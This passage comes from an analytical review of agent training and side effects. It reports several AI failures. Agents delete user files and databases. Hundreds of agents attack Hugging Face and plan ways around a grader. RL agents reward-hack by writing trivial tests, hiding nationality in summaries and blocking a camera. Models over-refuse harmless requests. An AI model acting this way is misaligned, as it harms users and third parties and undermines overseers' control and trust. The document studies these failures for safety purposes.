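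The averages aren't quite comparable. Xu and colleagues weight similar and unfamiliar tasks equally, while the earlier paper generally counts similar tasks twice. Using the earlier weighting would raise 60.8% to 62.7%. The 80.4% average also doesn't match the scores it combines, 76.2% on similar tasks and 82.3% on unfamiliar ones. The weighting that fits the paper's other rows would give 78.2%, so the table may contain an error. With both adjustments, the gap is still more than 15 points.

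The replication matched the earlier paper much more closely on everything else. RWML alone scored 32.7% compared with 32.6%, and RWML followed by task reward scored 84.4% compared with 87.9%. The supervised recipe seems unstable.

One possible cause is the model's low success rate at the start. After supervised prediction training, the model in the RWML paper completed only 2.8% of its tasks. If every task were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success only about 20% of the time, compared with 67% for the original model. GRPO gets no training signal from groups with no successes, so a few early successes could greatly affect the final result. Repeating the training several times would show how much the result depends on luck.

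The supervised training also taught the model to leave its reasoning empty, because the recorded transitions contain replies but no reasoning. The RWML researchers doubt that this explains all the damage. Supervised training also lowered the model's score on one broad test of general knowledge from 77.3% to 67.2%, while RWML lowered it only to 74.9%.

SPA shows that supervised training doesn't have to harm an agent in this way. It also fine-tunes a model on true next states, but it keeps the plan and the action in the training text, so the model keeps practicing how to play. Whether the model continues to reason and act while it learns to predict may matter more than whether researchers use supervised or reinforcement learning.

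### Other ways to teach prediction

Early Experience, a method from 2025, starts from expert demonstrations. In one version, the model tries alternatives to the expert's actions and learns both to predict their results and to imitate the expert. In another, a stronger model writes explanations of why the expert's action was better. The RWML paper reports that in the original experiments, the first version raised success in ALFWorld from 78.1% to 82.8% on similar tasks and from 64.1% to 70.3% on unfamiliar ones, compared with imitation alone. In the RWML paper's own reproduction, the two versions raised average success by less than one point. ALFWorld is a simple environment, and imitating an expert may already teach an agent much of what it needs to know about it.

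Dyna-Mind, also from 2025, trains a single model to simulate its environment and to act in it. RLVR-World uses reinforcement learning to train a separate world model, which other systems can use to plan or to evaluate a policy. The reward is designed for each task and can measure, for example, how accurately the model predicts particular properties of the next state. RLVR-World therefore tests whether reinforcement learning can produce a good predictor by rewarding prediction, not whether it can do so by rewarding task success.

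Meta's Code World Model learned from records of Python programs and from sessions in Docker, software that gives an agent an isolated computer to work on. Shrivastava and colleagues call it the closest comparison to their work, but their method doesn't need a separate collection of records or an extra training stage.

Several newer methods do not train the agent to predict every reply in full. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) argues that accurate predictions and good decisions are different goals. Its method asks the agent what it understands and what it is unsure about, then builds the training targets from the answers. The paper reports that this consistently beats ordinary next-state prediction, although all the trained models come from the Qwen family. *Model What Matters* (2026) uses the agent's next response to select the parts of a reply worth predicting.

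*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) trains the agent to prefer actions with better predicted results, which the losses in PaW and ECHO encourage only indirectly. During training, a separate world model predicts the result of each candidate action, and PPO's second network estimates how much reward would follow from that result. These estimates help determine which actions the update reinforces.

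### Larger models and results the agent doesn't see

The controlled comparisons above use fairly small models, so it is uncertain whether their results apply to the strongest current systems. The largest model is Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, which the RWML paper used for an additional test on $\tau^2$-Bench. GPT-5, prompted without further training, completed 80.3% of the tasks in that benchmark's official setting, while the 8-billion-parameter agent trained with RWML and task reward completed 46.0%.

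Studies also differ on whether larger models benefit more. With GRPO in WebShop, PaW's gain fell from 8.0 points for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.0 for one with 7 billion and 2.4 for one with 14 billion, but on TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO helped the larger model more. On $\tau^2$-Bench, RWML did little for Qwen2.5-7B but clearly helped two stronger models, perhaps because a model needs some skill to turn knowledge of the environment into better decisions. A larger model may already know how a simple game works but still have much to learn about a complicated server.

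Most of these methods also train the model to predict only the next reply. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that PaW doesn't directly teach an agent to predict further ahead. The agent on the server would be trained to predict the billing failure only if the episode ran past two in the morning and the agent saw the error.

An experiment by Shrivastava and colleagues suggests that the benefit of learning from predictions depends on what the agent can see. They took an agent already trained with ECHO and let it keep practicing with no task reward, learning only from the prediction loss. At its best point, the agent had improved by 10.0 points on Python tasks, where the terminal usually prints what a program did or why it failed. On a set of broader shell tasks, it got worse by 3.9 points. The researchers suspect this is because the shell tasks depend more on files, settings and running processes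 that the terminal output doesn't show.

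## Side effects and irreversible actions

When the agent on the server deletes the billing folder, it completes its task. The missing invoices are a side effect, a consequence that does not affect the task's reward. An agent can undo some side effects once it notices them, but it cannot restore a deleted folder that has no backup.

### What the reward leaves out

GRPO compares attempts only by their rewards. Suppose the model attempts the disk task eight times. In four attempts it deletes the folder immediately. In the other four it first checks which programs use the folder, finds that the billing program does, and deletes old logs instead. If all eight attempts free enough space, they earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the difference.

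If one of the careful attempts runs out of turns, seven attempts earn 1 and one earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. Each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The average advantage is +0.38 for the careless attempts and −0.38 for the careful ones, so the update favors deleting without looking.

A simple rule shows why better foresight wouldn't help here. Let $c$ be the cost of checking before an action, $p$ the chance that the action does harm, and $L$ the size of the loss. If a check reliably reveals the harm, it is worth making when

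$$c < pL$$

A company that would lose \$10,000 from late invoices should want the agent to check even if the probability $p$ of that loss is only 1%, because the expected loss is \$100 and a check takes a minute. During training, though, the loss $L$ is zero, so the agent has no reason to check, however high $p$ is and even if the agent knows it exactly.

A side effect can still lower the reward if it interferes with the task, for example if the agent later needs a file from the folder it deleted. But GRPO needs several attempts at the same task, so the training software has to restore the environment after each one, and damage from one attempt doesn't carry over to the next. Training on prediction reduced agents' invalid actions, but it doesn't remove the problem either, because the command that deletes the billing folder is valid.

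### Unforeseen harm and accepted harm

An agent may cause harm without foreseeing it, or it may foresee the harm and act anyway. LeCun's warning about agents that act without predicting the outcome applies only to unforeseen harm.

Researchers can test separately whether a model foresees what a command would do and whether it runs the command. They give one copy of the model the history up to the decision and ask what would happen if it ran the command. They then give a second copy the same history and let it act.

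| Answer when asked | The agent deletes the folder | The agent leaves the folder alone |
|---|---|---|
| The billing run will fail | It could foresee the harm but caused it anyway | It may have held back because of the harm |
| Nothing will break | It did not foresee the harm | It held back for some other reason |

The researchers need two copies because the question can act as a warning. An agent that has just explained how the billing run would fail is less likely to cause the failure.

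A model may work out that an action would cause harm when asked about it, yet never consider the harm during a task. If such a model deletes a folder, its answer wrongly suggests that it foresaw the harm and accepted it. Its chain of thought from the task may show whether it considered the harm, but not reliably.

Researchers could get stronger evidence by repeating the test with a billing program that reads its templates from somewhere else, so that deleting the folder is harmless. An agent that deletes the folder only in this version is responding to the consequence. If an agent leaves the folder alone in both versions, it is being cautious regardless of what the deletion would do.

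### Recognizing a risk and taking it

*LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind on nine models. A language model simulated the agents' tools by writing their replies. From 934 agent records, the researchers selected 328 in which the agent did something risky, and turned each into three tests.

In the knowledge test, the model reads a short description of what an agent did and judges whether the action is risky. In one example, a user with a nearly full disk asks for more space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter. In the identification test, the model makes the same judgment from the full record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. In the execution test, the model gets the record up to just before the risky action and continues as the agent. Another language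 model rates the safety of what the agent does from 0 to 3, and only a 3 passes.

The table shows five of the models. In the last column, the agent's prompt also included safety guidelines.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with safety guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.7% | 85.1% | 7.6% | Not tested |
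| DeepSeek's ordinary model | 99.3% | 63.1% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% |

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model, recognized the risk in 88.4% of the full records but failed the execution test in 84.4% of the same cases. These groups must overlap, so in at least 72.8% of the cases R1 recognized the risk when asked and still didn't act safely. An inability to see the risk therefore can't explain most of its failures.

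However, that conclusion depends on how strongly a "yes" answer indicates foresight. Every case was risky, so a model that labeled everything risky would have scored 100% on the first two tests. Llama 3.1 8B did better than the much stronger GPT-4o at identification, but this might only reflect a greater tendency to answer "yes". A fairer test would include safe records. Labeling an action risky is also easier than predicting what it will do. A model could answer "yes" about the deleted folder without predicting that invoices would be affected.

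The low execution scores don't measure how often these agents behave safely in ordinary work. Tang and colleagues chose the cases because agents had already done something risky in them, and they counted even slightly imperfect actions as failures.

The safety guidelines raised R1's score by 53.6 points, the largest gain among the eight models that received them. R1 could therefore act safely in most of these situations. The guidelines may have led it to consider risks it would otherwise have overlooked. But they also stressed that safety mattered, so R1 could also have improved if it had already noticed the risks and ignored them. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask one group of agents to list the likely results of each action, without telling them to be safe.

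Tang and colleagues also had each model check its own proposed actions. One copy of the model rewrote the situation as a general description, another looked for risks, and the agent tried again if the check found one. Across eight models, the average pass rate rose from 14% to 69%, and R1 reached 78.1%. The agents did better when a separate step made them look for risks they could already recognize. Wang and colleagues' agents similarly did better with lookahead.

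None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. R1's execution score was 4.3 points above that of DeepSeek's ordinary model, which the paper calls V2.5 in one table and V3 in another. Even if it was V3, which shares R1's pretrained network, R1's later training also included rewards for harmlessness, which could explain the difference. Tang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the gap between recognizing risks and avoiding them exists partly because most safety training uses conversations in which the model answers questions and doesn't act.

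### Caution that follows the wording

Safety training can also teach a model to react to how a request sounds. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process because of the word "kill". They call this consequence-blindness and built a test for it from 600 requests. Each request combines a background sentence that sounds dangerous or innocent with a question whose answer is harmful or harmless.

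A model that attends to consequences should base its refusals on the question and ignore the tone of the background. The table compares three reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models. The last column combines both kinds of error with ratings of the answers, and lower is better.

| Model | Answered harmful requests that sound innocent | Refused harmless requests that sound dangerous | Combined score |
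|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 22.0% | 42.7% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 57.1% | 26.7% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.6% | 9.3% | 0.31 |

In Wu and colleagues' results, training for reasoning has no consistent effect on consequence-blindness. They conclude that it makes the problem worse, mainly because models refuse more harmless requests, but only the Qwen3 pair fits this description. The two DeepSeek models refuse far fewer harmless requests than their counterparts and answer more harmful ones. These two models also learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's output, so they are poor evidence about reinforcement learning.

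The researchers also prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to think about consequences. They tested it on persuasively disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests that contained alarming words.

| Instruction | Answered disguised harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 65.6% |
| Be safe | 35.0% | 45.7% |
| Consider the consequences | 27.0% | 50.0% |

Instructing the model to consider consequences worked better than a general instruction to be safe, on both harmful and harmless requests. But the model refused more harmless requests than it did with no instruction, so part of the effect was general caution and only part came from distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. On two other kinds of attack, the general safety instruction worked slightly better.

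Training gave a similar but clearer result for one model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences and another on general safety reasoning about the same prompts. The copy trained on consequences answered fewer harmful requests on a standard test (15.9% vs. 22.2%) and more harmless ones (67.9% vs. 62.4%). A model that had only become more cautious would have answered fewer of both. The differences for Qwen2.5-7B were in the same direction but smaller.

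These are requests for information, so the model has to judge what a person might do with the answer, not predict how a server will respond to a command. But an agent could make the same mistake. It might hesitate to kill a frozen program, even though doing so is harmless, and readily tidy up a folder called "old_stuff" that the billing program still needs.

### OpenAI's scores for avoiding destructive actions

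Developers can also include a particular side effect in the reward, as OpenAI did for Codex, its family of coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they found edits the user had made while the models were working. Ordinary instructions such as "clean the folder" can also lead to commands that delete work.

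To address this, the company added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning. This user made edits that conflicted with the agent's, and the agent earned reward if it didn't undo them. In the rule above, $L$ was then no longer zero for this kind of loss.

OpenAI also built a test of whether the agent preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 66%, GPT-5.1-Codex 70% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 75%. The card describes the new training only for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If the earlier models didn't have it, the training can explain at most 5 of the 9 points gained, and other differences between the models may also have affected the scores.

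OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same training and a new instruction in the Codex software that tells the model to ask the user about conflicting edits before it continues. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, gives scores of 66%, 76% and 88% for successive models, the last being GPT-5.3-Codex. By these figures, the failure rate fell from 34% to 12%, which, as thezvi points out, is still high enough to worry about. If the test used the new instruction, some of the latest improvement may come from the prompt.

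A higher score means the agent shows more restraint, which may or may not come from predicting consequences. Training rewarded the agent for leaving a user's edits alone, and it could learn that as a fixed habit without considering what would happen if it undid them. The test also resembles the training, so the agent might not show the same restraint with the billing folder, which nobody edited while the agent was working.

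Researchers could test for prediction by comparing two versions of the same case. In one, undoing the user's edit would destroy the only copy of an afternoon's work. In the other, the user has saved the work elsewhere and the edit is breaking the program. An agent acting only from habit would treat these alike, while one that predicts the result should be much more willing to undo the edit in the second case.

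### What the incident records support

Reports of real incidents usually describe what an agent did but not what it expected. In *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a personal blog post, Vaughan (2026) collects users' complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Matt Shumer, a chief executive, reported that it wiped nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database, which holds the live data of a running service, after the agent ran "destructive integration tests" on its own initiative.

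If the agent itself called the tests destructive, it presumably knew that they would erase data. But it may have mistaken the live database for a test copy, in which case it correctly predicted what the command would do but didn't foresee the harm. The record doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so we can't tell whether it foresaw the harm.

0dev, an anonymous site, reports that OpenAI's fixes included telling Codex not to reuse the system's environment variables, named settings that often hold folder locations. This is weak evidence about the deleted files, but if the report is right, some of the commands may have deleted a different folder from the one the agent intended, which would again be a failure of prediction.

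In every incident Vaughan describes, the agent had full access to the computer. None happened inside Codex's sandbox, which restricts the files an agent can change. Such limits can prevent damage whether or not the agent foresees it.

The Hugging Face case left a much better record of what agents were thinking. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on computer-security tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

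The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task but almost always went ahead with it. One acknowledged this, noted that its task was impossible and that its peers were taking part, and decided to continue. This is evidence of the second failure, in which an agent knows what is wrong with an action and takes it anyway.

An agent can know that an action is unauthorized without predicting the damage it would do. Most of the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote on this point concerns permission and ethics, and little of it concerns what the attack would do to Hugging Face. One exception is an agent that noticed it could reboot or delete the company's running machines. It saw a serious ethical risk and held back, but kept using its illegitimate access in other ways.

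Some agents predicted consequences for their own score much more carefully. Before submitting its work, one considered a trick to influence the grading. It estimated that the trick could help less than 5% of the time and might ruin its result more than 20% of the time, so it dropped the plan. An automated analysis found that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour were interested in how the scoring worked. One would expect this from agents that had learned to predict what affects reward, but the investigation didn't compare them with the same models before reinforcement learning.

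The agents' foresight was also flawed, because they planned around a mistaken belief about their environment. They had worked out the answers to their tasks early on, but believed that a grader would read their records and disqualify them for how they had found them. They spent days looking for ways around this check. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI never implemented the check, so the agents could have simply submitted their answers.

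The findings about whether agents knew they were out of bounds come from samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and they warn that these models were often unreliable. They also took the written reasoning as evidence of the agents' motives, though it may not fully reflect them.

Other incidents appear to involve knowing violations. The Decoder describes a report on 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Because these cases include only deliberate acts, they can't show how common it is for agents to foresee and accept harm compared with causing harm they didn't foresee.

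### MONA and the overseer's foresight

An agent can also avoid harm that it doesn't foresee if someone else foresees it during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method based on this idea. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that increase the immediate reward plus the rewards that follow:

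$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's judgment:

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action helps or harms future prospects.

Suppose deleting the folder earns an immediate reward of 1 and moving it earns 0.8, because moving takes longer. An overseer who knows about the billing program might give deleting an approval of −2 and moving 0. The totals are then −1 and 0.8, so the agent learns to move the folder. An overseer who doesn't know about the billing program gives both actions 0, so the agent learns to delete the folder. The agent doesn't need to know about the invoices in either case.

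Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to earn reward in a way its developers wouldn't want. Reinforcement learning may teach agents to plan this way. They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In one experiment, the agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which was graded on those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad programs could pass. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as measured by tests it hadn't written.

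In the other experiment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers had built the data so that whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA agent's accuracy hardly changed.

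Both methods started from the same model and used the same rewards, so the experiments isolate the effect of letting later rewards reinforce earlier actions. They show that this can teach a language model to prepare for a later step. But reward could have reinforced the revealing summaries even if the model predicted nothing, so the experiments are not proof of prediction.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent had to push a box into a hole. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent that learned from rewards many steps ahead blocked the camera with one box so that it could score twice, while an agent that learned only from immediate reward and approval did not. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to learn from rewards further ahead to do the task well, which weakens the case for a short-sighted agent when its overseer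 has poor foresight.

The approval also has to be a prediction. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based it on results instead. They let a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the copy's reward as the approval. The agent then went back to hiding nationality in its summaries.

If developers delay the disk task's reward until the billing program has run, a failed run can lower the reward, so training can correct the agent even if nobody expected the harm. But the agent could learn to make a failed run look successful. MONA removes that incentive, though it counts only the harms that the overseer anticipates.

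MONA also can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, and an agent can delete a folder with one command. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that an agent can't do unacceptable damage in one of them, so the overseer would have to judge the deletion command as a separate step. They accept that MONA may stop an agent from learning excellent strategies that no overseer understands. For current systems, they advise better monitoring instead of MONA.

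The overseer has to give approval only during training, so they can take time over it and could even consult a research team or a prediction market. The agent may still learn only a habit from the approval. If a MONA agent doesn't delete the billing folder, someone would have to ask it what the deletion would do to find out whether it had learned the reason for leaving the folder alone.
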